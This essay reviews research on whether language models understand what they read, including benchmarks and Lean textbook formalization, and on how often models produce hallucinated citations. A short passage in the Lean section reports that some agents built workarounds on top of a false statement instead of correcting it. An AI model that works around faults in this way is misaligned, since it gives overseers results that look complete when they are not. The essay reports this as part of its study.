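Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a web page showing individual answers from the benchmark, includes a game theory answer that may have been marked incorrectly. In the task, a couple choose what to wear on a first date. If they both dress up, John's payoff is +2 and Alexa's is −3. The model has to make the game symmetric, so that payoffs don't depend on who is who. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both people +2 for dressing up and equal payoffs for every other outcome. This looks right, but the benchmark marked it wrong.

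The researchers also ran an automated test in which a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, including cases where the model had deliberately inserted an error and then missed it. In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer as incorrect. This is a real failure to recognize a correct answer, but a student who had asked only the original question would still have received a correct answer.

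These objections weaken the claim that the models' definitions were a facade, but the argument about exams still contains a useful point. When a person does well on an exam, we have some idea of what else they can do from experience with other people. A model may have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, so someone who wants it to classify cases should test it on that task. For the same reason, a silly mistake about a rhyme is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than it would be about a person's.

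All seven models are now old, so a failure rate from early 2025 is a poor guide to how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would fail. The researchers published their data, so anyone can ask a newer model the same questions. Testing people on them would also be worthwhile.

### Questions about a model's own explanation

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) tests models on follow-up questions without an outside exam. A model writes a detailed explanation of a concept, uses it to write multiple-choice questions with answers, and then answers those questions without seeing the explanation.

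A study reported in January 2025 tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 405B and o1-preview. It used 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories in MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of academic knowledge that covers subjects such as history, biology, mathematics and physics. Each model also reworded every question three times, to check whether it gave the same answer.

The models generally did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro. The drop was large in biology and psychology, where their MMLU-Pro scores were high, and smaller in law and engineering. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models can write detailed explanations of concepts they don't fully understand.

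That is one possible reason for the drop. The explanation may also have contained a mistake, or the question may have had two defensible answers. The new questions could have several correct options, so they may have been harder than the originals.

The consistency scores don't show which explanation is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.97 on a scale where 1 means choosing the same option for all four wordings of a question. A question's score drops by 0.25 for each additional option chosen, so Claude changed its answer on at most about one question in eight. Most of its wrong answers were therefore probably the same each time. Either a fixed misconception or a faulty answer key would produce this pattern.

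A model could also get full marks for a false explanation. If it wrongly claimed that rereading works better when the test comes days later, wrote a question about this, and then answered in line with its claim, the method would count the answer as correct. The score measures whether a model's answers are consistent with its explanations, which is only part of understanding.

The reported correlation between these scores and MMLU-Pro is 0.361, so one score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. The paper's abstract calls this correlation strong, but its results section more reasonably calls it moderate. A strong correlation would be some evidence that the method measures general ability.

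### Translating textbooks into Lean

The strongest evidence that newer models can use what they read comes from translating mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small program checks that every step of a proof follows. The model has to state each definition precisely enough for later proofs to work, and supply the steps that the author skipped as obvious.

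*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics about counting and arranging objects. The system used about 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and finished within a week at an estimated cost of $100,000. It produced about 130,000 lines of code, covering all 340 definitions and theorems that the researchers had targeted.

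Some agents translated definitions and theorems, leaving out the proofs, and others filled in the proofs. Separate agents then compared the statements with the book and reviewed the quality of the code. An agent could add its work to the shared project only if the whole project still ran and both reviewers approved.

Copying can't explain much of the agents' success. They had no internet access, and the researchers chose a book whose contents were mostly missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The textbook may well have been in the model's training data, but recalling its text wouldn't have been enough to write working proofs in Lean. The agents did have the book's complete proofs to work from, and following and expanding an argument is easier than discovering one.

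The project accepted work from only about 3,500 of its agents. Many others stopped because of technical faults or because they depended on unfinished work, and some wasted effort on exercises they had been told to skip. A reader who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem gets one answer that no reviewer or proof checker has examined.

A project on probability theory provides a good example of an agent noticing an error. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, describes the ongoing translation of a fourteen-chapter undergraduate textbook. Theorem 1.2 concerns the Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which adds up the values of a function f, weighting each by how much a second function α changes. The theorem takes a point c between a and b, and asserts that

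∫ₐᵇ f dα = ∫ₐᶜ f dα + ∫꜀ᵇ f dα

whenever the two integrals on the right exist. An AI agent flagged this as false and produced a counterexample.

A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose f is 0 up to and including c and 1 after it, while α is 0 before c and 1 from c onwards. On the left-hand piece f is always 0, and on the right-hand piece α is constant, so both integrals are 0. Over the whole interval, a step that straddles c contributes 0 or 1 depending on where in the step we evaluate f, however small the step is. The sums therefore don't converge, and the integral over the whole interval doesn't exist.

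The textbook rules this out with an earlier general assumption about f and α, but the theorem doesn't repeat it. The agent was right that the theorem is false as printed. A careful student who remembered the assumption might have found nothing wrong, so a model could also flag the theorem because it had lost track of the context. Either way, the agent did more than paraphrase the theorem, because a paraphrase would have repeated the mistake.

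### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement written in code, but not whether that statement means the same as the one in the book. Suppose a book proves that the sum of any two odd numbers is even, but a model translates this as "there are two odd numbers whose sum is even". Lean will accept 1 + 1 = 2 as a complete proof of the translation, even though this doesn't prove the book's claim about all odd numbers.

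This happened in less obvious ways in the real projects. In Shum's project, an early definition of variance ran without errors but left out a condition that the book requires. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so the code could still produce a number when the variance didn't exist. Shum's project therefore includes a separate review of each statement against the book after Lean has accepted the proof.

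The Meta system had the most trouble with the Bender–Knuth involution, a procedure for rearranging numbers in a table. The book defines it over five pages, with worked examples and drawings. Agents wrote two versions, both wrong. One skipped a step that matches up entries, and the other included that step but then picked entries from the wrong end of a row.

Other agents proved results about the broken definitions wherever those results happened to hold. When a result was false, they often found a counterexample and left a note, but they didn't trace the problem back to the definition. The system completed every target after the researchers paused it several times to have other agents diagnose what was blocking progress. The researchers checked some of the key statements by hand and acknowledge that others may not match the book.

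In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) needed far more human work to translate a logic textbook using agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. One of the book's rules lets someone conclude that everything has a property after proving it for an arbitrary object y. The rule has two side conditions, one of which is that no earlier assumption mentions y. Without it, someone could assume that y is even, conclude that y is even, and then conclude that every number is even.

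The agent left out both conditions. The condition about earlier assumptions came at the end of a long definition. Lean accepted the result because a definition can be valid in Lean even if the rule of logic it states is faulty. The mistake came to light only when an agent kept failing to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the missing condition.

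Feng and colleagues spent about six person-months on this kind of correction. They directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Agents often missed assumptions introduced far from where the book used them. Some agents also built workarounds on top of a false statement instead of correcting it.

They then used the corrected translation to test 17 models on 327 definitions, theorems and other items from the book. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 tied for the highest score, at only 20.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote valid Lean code for 98.5% of the items when it could test and revise its work, but only 18% of its translations matched the reference version.

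These scores probably understate what the models understood. The software that compared the translations was designed to be cautious, so it could reject a correct one if it couldn't confirm that the two versions were equivalent. Even so, running without errors is clearly weak evidence that a translation is faithful.

The contrast with Meta's 340 out of 340 is partly due to differences in measurement. Meta's agents had a week and thousands of attempts, and other agents were the main judges of whether a statement matched the book. The models in the logic test had at most 20 turns per item, and their answers were compared strictly with a version that experts had corrected. A complete set of checked proofs is good evidence that a model can reason from the definitions it wrote, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether it read the book correctly.

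### From mathematics to history and biology

Reading any textbook takes some of the skills used in these projects. A history chapter may state on its second page that it covers only the northern states, and a reader has to remember this when a conclusion about wages appears twenty pages later. The Lean projects show that recent models can often keep track of such conditions through long arguments, though they sometimes lose track of them. The successes would be hard to explain if the models could only repeat familiar phrases.

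But the agents in these projects used Lean, which detects when a step fails, so they could try again until it worked. No program can check claims in history or biology this way, such as a claim about the causes of the First World War. A model that misread the chapter could write several more paragraphs based on the mistake with no visible sign of error.

Concepts outside mathematics also tend to have less definite boundaries. A common definition of a species, as organisms that can interbreed, is little use for bacteria, and historians disagree about which uprisings count as revolutions. Applying these concepts takes judgement about unclear cases. This may partly explain why the models in the potemkin experiment defined psychological biases well but often disagreed with psychologists about real posts.

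Biology textbooks are also difficult because they put much of their content into diagrams. Feng and colleagues found that items with figures or informal notation were the hardest to translate, even in a logic textbook. A model that reads a chapter's text well may still misread an arrow in a diagram of a metabolic pathway.

Many questions in biology have definite answers. After a model explains how insulin lowers blood sugar, a biologist can ask it to predict what happens when cells stop responding to insulin, then check the prediction. A historian could run a similar test by giving the model an unfamiliar letter from the period a chapter covers and asking whether the letter supports the chapter's argument. Two good historians could disagree about the answer, so the grader would have to judge the model's reasons as well as its conclusion.

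## What counts as a hallucinated citation, and how common they are

Checking a reference is usually easier than judging whether a model has understood a history chapter. Anyone with access to the journal can look for the article in the issue cited, whereas judging comprehension can take a historian. Yet published rates of hallucinated citations range from about four in every 100,000 references to almost all of them. Some researchers count only works that don't exist, while others include real works with wrong details. Some ask a model for references and check the answers, while others search published papers for references that a model may have written.

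### Kinds of error

The fabricated citation and the corrupted citation in the worked example are both hallucinated citations. An unsupported citation has every detail right but does not support the claim it accompanies, so finding one means reading the work as well as looking it up. A cited web address may also not work.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Hartwell and Oduya's 2012 article, which nobody wrote |
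| Corrupted citation | Karpicke and Roediger's 2008 paper in *Science*, with the year 2010 and the wrong journal |
| Unsupported citation | Roediger and Karpicke's 2006 paper, as evidence that recall practice works better than rereading after five minutes |
| Dead link | An address on a university's website that returns "page not found" |

A link can be dead without being hallucinated. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the link as stale if the archive has a copy, since the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

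### Cases that are hard to classify

Researchers often post a paper as a preprint before a journal or conference publishes it, and the two versions can have different years, page numbers and identifiers. Citing the preprint isn't a mistake, so Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, accept a detail if it matches any version in their records. They check each detail separately, so a reference with the preprint's year and the journal's page numbers would apparently pass, although it describes neither version. Their records listed a preprint for only five of the 247 AI papers they first sampled. AI researchers routinely post preprints, so the test probably marked some legitimate references as wrong.

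A reference with a real title but the wrong authors is harder to classify. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a published reference to a paper called "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The title, conference and identifier are correct, but the three well-known researchers listed as authors had nothing to do with it. This is a corrupted citation, because a reader can still find the work.

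Researchers would classify the same reference differently. Denny and colleagues call it hallucinated because it contains false information. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether the title exists, so it would treat the reference as real. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) requires at least two wrong details to call a reference hallucinated if a similar paper exists, so it would probably not count this one. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation real only if a publication closely matches both its title and its authors, so it might class this one as fabricated.

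A work that no database lists may still exist, such as a local government report, a book from a small publisher or a conference paper from last month. Linardon and colleagues therefore searched several databases and then looked through the journal issue where the article should have appeared. This method gives convincing evidence, but it would take far too long for millions of references.

Google Scholar can list a work because other papers cite it, even if it has no record of the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for works they couldn't trace to any publication. An author who finds such an entry may copy it in good faith, so a hallucinated citation in a paper doesn't prove that the paper's author used a language model.

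People also made many citation errors before language models existed. About one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, according to reviews mentioned in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Databases also introduce errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the record. In 229 cases, the printed paper was correct but the database had garbled the reference, in one case turning the surname "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

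### References from memory

The simplest test is to ask a model for references without letting it search. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short papers on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

Linardon and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o in June 2025. They asked it for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one giving an overview and the other covering digital treatments, with at least 20 references per review. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 references, or 19.9%. The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less than depression.

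Of the 141 references to real works, 64 had at least one error, most often in the DOI, an identifier that should link to the publisher's page. That left 77 of the 176 references, or 44%, completely correct. GPT-4o also gave DOIs for 33 references to works that don't exist, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who clicked the link and saw a journal page might easily assume the reference was genuine.

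The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large, but GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and review type. If a model tends to invent several references in the same answer, these 176 references are weaker evidence than references from 176 separate requests would be. The results for the two review types were also inconsistent. GPT-4o fabricated a larger share of references in the specialised review than in the general one for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%), but a smaller share for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%).

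A test of newer models suggests that fabricated references cluster by topic. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in intensive care for the brain, with search turned off and instructions not to invent anything (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*). Grok-4 made no errors on one topic but fabricated nine of its ten references on each of two others.

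Overall, Grok-4 fabricated 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% and DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8%. If errors in real references count as well, the rates rise to 73%, 69% and 23%. DeepSeek-V3 was the oldest of the three, so a newer model doesn't necessarily produce more accurate references.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of models, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models, without web access, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% cited a work that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. Only 14.9% cited a real work and got the identifier, journal, year and listed authors right.

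The average combines models with very different rates. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. Someone who wants as few false references as possible might prefer Opus 4.8, while someone who plans to check every reference might get more use out of Sonnet 4.5.

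Even good models often cited a real paper but got its authors wrong. The table compares three models that named a real paper with a working identifier almost equally often. The middle column covers only those references, while the other two cover all responses.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors correct | Every checked detail correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
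| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

In most references with the wrong authors, the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Someone who checked only the title, year and first author would miss this error. It matters less to a student who just wants to find the paper than to a researcher who wants to credit its authors.

Some features of the test probably made fabrication more likely. In the published papers, 50 of the 69 missing references had been fabricated. Some of those passages may not fit any real work, in which case the best response would be to decline. The prompt also required every detail of the reference, including an identifier. But the researchers didn't check whether a cited paper supported the passage, so a model could get full marks for citing a real but irrelevant one.

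The five models from 2026 did better than the rest, fabricating 35.3% of their references and getting every detail right in 31.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after this test and could do better. Many people use such models with web search, which changes the task.

### References with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search turned on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for a BibTeX entry, which stores the author, title, year and other details of a reference in separate fields. This is easier than suggesting references on a topic, because the user has already identified a paper that exists.

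The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. That may seem like a steep drop, but it would have been steeper if errors were spread at random. If each of nine fields had an independent 83.6% chance of being right, the share of fully correct entries would be

0.836⁹ ≈ 0.20

or about 20%. Some fields don't apply to every paper, and the average entry had 8.3 fields to check, which raises the expected share to about 23%. The actual share was more than twice that, so errors must have clustered in some entries and left others untouched.

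When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. When the first author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, but a wrong title came with a wrong first author only 33% of the time. A wrong author often means that the model has the wrong paper, while a wrong title may just be missing a word or be formatted incorrectly. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest checking the author, year and journal first, since a reference with all three correct is unlikely to describe a different paper.

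Of the 1,372 entries with an error, however, only 14 took three or more fields from a different source, while 895 had just one or two faulty fields. Many of the faults were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of all fields, invented 1.8%, took 1.0% from the wrong source and got 3.5% partly right. An entry that only lacks an issue number is incomplete rather than hallucinated, so the share of references with an error, almost half, overstates the share that were hallucinated.

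The scoring was generous about author names because it compared only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every author's surname to match, accuracy for this field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. About a third of the entries that failed the stricter check had a shortened author list, and about another quarter differed only in how a name was written.

Accuracy depended heavily on how popular and how recent the paper was. The models got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, a drop of 27.7 percentage points from popular to recent. They searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a failure to search can't explain most of the drop. The drop also varied widely between models, at 9.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 38.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A student who gets a perfect reference for a classic paper may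 not get one for a paper published last month.

### Fetching the record from a database

Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a tool that retrieves references without a language model, through a service connected to several catalogues. They had each model write its entry first, then fetched the database record, checked that the titles were similar and asked the model to correct its entry. The share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields they had previously got right.

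Rao and Callison-Burch also let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 use the tool while searching. This helped less, raising the two models' accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, and it introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. They conclude that searching and correcting work better as separate steps.

This may be true, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. In the two-step version, as they describe it, the program looked up each paper using the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, while models using the tool themselves first had to find the right address or DOI. A person who starts with only a title must also find it, so the gain to 78.3% may be hard to reproduce in ordinary use.

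The database remedy also works only if the database contains the work. When the models used the tool themselves, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, and the share was higher for recent papers. A failed lookup doesn't show that the work is fabricated, but it is a reason to check further.

### Web addresses

Many chatbots support their answers with links instead of full references. Rao and colleagues checked the links from ten systems built on models from 2024 and 2025, including two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% both failed and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. The researchers classed this second group as hallucinated.

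Google's deep research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the most links, averaging 113 per question, and had the highest rate of hallucinated ones. OpenAI's agent also gave many links, but only 3.5% were hallucinated. Another 6.6% were stale, which suggests it took them from real but outdated search results. Four other OpenAI models gave no stale links, so all their failed links were apparently invented.

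Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but some could be too high. A real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine copied it would count as hallucinated. This is most likely to affect obscure pages, which are also the hardest for a reader to trace in another way.

In a separate test on expert questions, Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks whether links work and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude links the program couldn't classify, often because a website blocked it or charged for access. Such links made up about a fifth of the total for GPT-5.1 and Claude. When the researchers opened a sample of them in a real browser, 89% led to a working page or to one that blocked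 automated visitors.

Checking whether a link works is therefore an easy way to catch many invented addresses. But a page can load and have nothing to do with the claim, so a citation with a working link may still be unsupported.

### Hallucinated citations at conferences

Some researchers have tested what models produce when asked for references. Others have examined published papers to find out how many hallucinated citations get into print. Some of the clearest results come from AI and computing conferences, which have few enough papers for people to check the suspicious references by hand.

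Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged references whose titles it couldn't match to a database, and the researchers then searched for them. They found 20 papers with at least one hallucinated citation in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the sample, the share was 3.7%.

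The software flagged 2,950 papers, ten times as many as turned out to have a hallucinated citation. Most of the false alarms came from papers with a single suspicious reference, often because the software had misread the text. The researchers confirmed a hallucinated citation in about three-quarters of the papers with four or more suspicious references. The true number could be higher than they report, since they focused on references that mentioned certain conferences or the preprint server arXiv.

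Other conferences have had similar problems. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Another such conference, ICLR 2026, checked references automatically and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but reported a significant rate of false positives. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

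Badalova and Mayr also tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had a problem. One tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. At those rates, it would probably catch all three fabricated references in a list of 1,000 but also raise about 500 false alarms. RefChecker may do better on ordinary references, but a person would still need to check its results before accusing anyone.

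Denny and colleagues looked at 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. After checking the suspicious ones by hand, they confirmed 30 hallucinated citations in 14 papers, all from 2025 and early 2026. Thirteen were apparently complete inventions. The other 17 had a real title but at least some false authors, so a search for nonexistent titles would have missed them. Topaz and colleagues found similar errors in their test of 26 models.

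### Two audits of millions of references

Zhao and colleagues searched for nonexistent titles on a much larger scale, in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN, and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles. They looked up each title in two large databases, removed references to sources such as news articles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

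Some real references fail such a search because the title is misspelled or the databases have gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often titles failed to match up to late 2022, before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase after that as hallucinations. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% had none afterwards. In a million later references, the estimate would be 3,000 hallucinated citations, though nobody could say which of the 13,000 unmatched references they were.

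By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN were hallucinated. Assuming the trend continued through December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 in these four collections contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. Peer review didn't remove many of them. Of the unmatched references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the version a journal published.

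In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and four colleagues checked references in 2.5 million PubMed Central papers dating from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the reference. If the two didn't match, it searched for the title in four databases. If none had it, the researchers classed the reference as fabricated.

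An audit of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones, spread over 2,810 papers. According to CIDRAP, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The figure rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references cited works that don't exist. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

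### Why the two audits disagree

The totals of 146,932 and 4,046 cover different years and collections, so comparing them directly exaggerates the disagreement. Both audits include PubMed Central, which allows a fairer comparison. In the last three months of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper on average, so that is roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same collection a few months earlier was 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

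Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit left out references without an identifier, which reduced the total from 125.6 million to 97.1 million. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it is more likely to lack one. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others. Publishers often add identifiers by matching references to a database, which would widen the difference in print.

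The *Lancet* audit also counted only references it found evidence against. When its software flagged a reference, it was right about 91% of the time, but the researchers didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Their total is best read as a rough minimum, since it may include some false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues' method can include references that have no identifier, but it assumes that nothing else changed. If authors began citing more works that were too new or too obscure for the databases, the share of unmatched titles would rise without any hallucination. The researchers ran several checks on their estimates, and fields with more signs of AI writing had higher rates, so such changes are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The method also misses real titles with false authors. The researchers expect these errors to be relatively uncommon, but they accounted for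 17 of the 30 cases in computing education.

The true rate of fabricated citations in PubMed Central is therefore probably well above the *Lancet* figure, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to the overall scale. The *Lancet* audit is more useful to editors because it identifies particular references they can look up and correct.

Neither audit measures how often a model gets a reference wrong. The share of hallucinated citations in print depends roughly on three things:

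share in print ≈ share of references that come from models × models' error rate × share of errors that authors and editors miss

Suppose people miss half of all hallucinated references. If 3% of references come from models that hallucinate 20% of the time, then about 0.3% of references in print will be hallucinated. The result is the same if 30% come from models that hallucinate 2% of the time. An audit can't distinguish between these cases, and it usually can't show which model an author used, if any. The *Lancet* audit also lists fraud and paper mills (businesses that sell fake or poor-quality research papers) as possible causes.

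The number of hallucinated citations in print could keep rising even as models improve, because more authors use them without checking the references.

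## Why models invent references while doing other tasks well

A model that has learned to add can work out 572 + 389 even if it has never seen that sum, because addition follows rules. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic, and they call facts like the page on which a paper begins arbitrary. Unless it makes a lucky guess, a model can only give the right page number if that number was in its training data and the model retained it.

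### A regular format with arbitrary contents

Much of explaining a chapter is systematic in this sense. A model that has learned how conditions limit conclusions can work out advice like the tip about next week's exam in the worked example, even for a passage it has never seen.

Models also learn the format of a reference easily, because their training data contain huge numbers of similar reference lists. Some of the numbers follow a pattern too. *Psychological Science* publishes one volume a year, so volume 17 belongs to 2006 and volume 21 to 2010. The corrupted citation in the worked example pairs the year and volume correctly, although the paper appeared in a different journal. The fabricated one does too, since volume 104 of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* came out in 2012.

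But the year and volume don't determine who wrote the article on page 311, or whether any article starts there. A false reference can therefore be correct in every detail a model could infer and still have the wrong author and page number, which the model would have had to memorize. Such a reference looks convincing to a reader who knows the journal but not the paper.

Reasoning for longer helps much more with systematic facts than with arbitrary ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably found one. Part of the difficulty is that the models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of as letters, and spelling it out solves this. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday or a paper's page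 range in a similar way.

### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala prove that a model trained to predict text well should produce false statements about some arbitrary facts, even if everything in its training data is true. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × (F ÷ H) − 7 ÷ √n

Here S is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, M is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts of the relevant type, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact.

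S matters because it estimates how much the model hasn't seen. If 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears in no other document, then a document removed at random has a 20% chance of containing a fact missing from the rest. A new document is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new documents should contain a fact missing from the training data. This way of using things seen once to estimate the unseen goes back to Alan Turing.

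Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model that writes text is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because poor probabilities make for poor predictions.

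If 20% of new documents contain a fact that wasn't in the training data, a well-calibrated model will put about 20% of its probability on statements that weren't in that data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The F ÷ H term accounts for lucky guesses. It is tiny for statements about who ate what for lunch and where, because so many combinations are possible. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is about 0.82 and the bound becomes useless. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions with one correct answer, in which the equivalent term for birthdays is only about half a percentage point. The later version also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, which the original left out.

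The last term allows for chance differences between training sets, and it shrinks as the number of documents grows. Suppose that 20% of facts appear once, miscalibration is 3%, there is one true fact for every million falsehoods, and the model learns from a million documents. The bound is then

0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.163

so at least 16.3% of the model's statements of this type would be false.

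Not every AI system has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of answers could avoid it by replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would predict ordinary text very badly, so its miscalibration would be large and the bound would allow a hallucination rate of zero. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

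### Why the bound may not cover references

Kalai and Vempala think the bound probably doesn't explain hallucinated citations, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. If only 1% of references appeared once and the other figures stayed the same, the bound would fall below zero and put no limit on how accurate a model could be.

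They also describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once. This model memorises every fact in its training data, which would be impractical, but the example shows that statistics alone don't prevent a model from getting nearly all references right.

This argument works better for some references than others. A paper from the last few weeks of the training period may have appeared only once, or not at all. An older paper's title may appear much more often than its page numbers, because lecturers and journalists rarely give a full reference when they mention a paper. So the bound could still matter for page numbers or long author lists, even if it doesn't matter for titles.

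Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited capacity is part of the problem for most published papers. A model may have more weights than there are papers in the world, but those weights also have to store grammar, history, computer code and everything else it has learned.

Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of a limited model, a trigram model, which chooses each word using only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Modern models don't have this limitation, but they could similarly fail to retain a reference that appeared many times in their training data.

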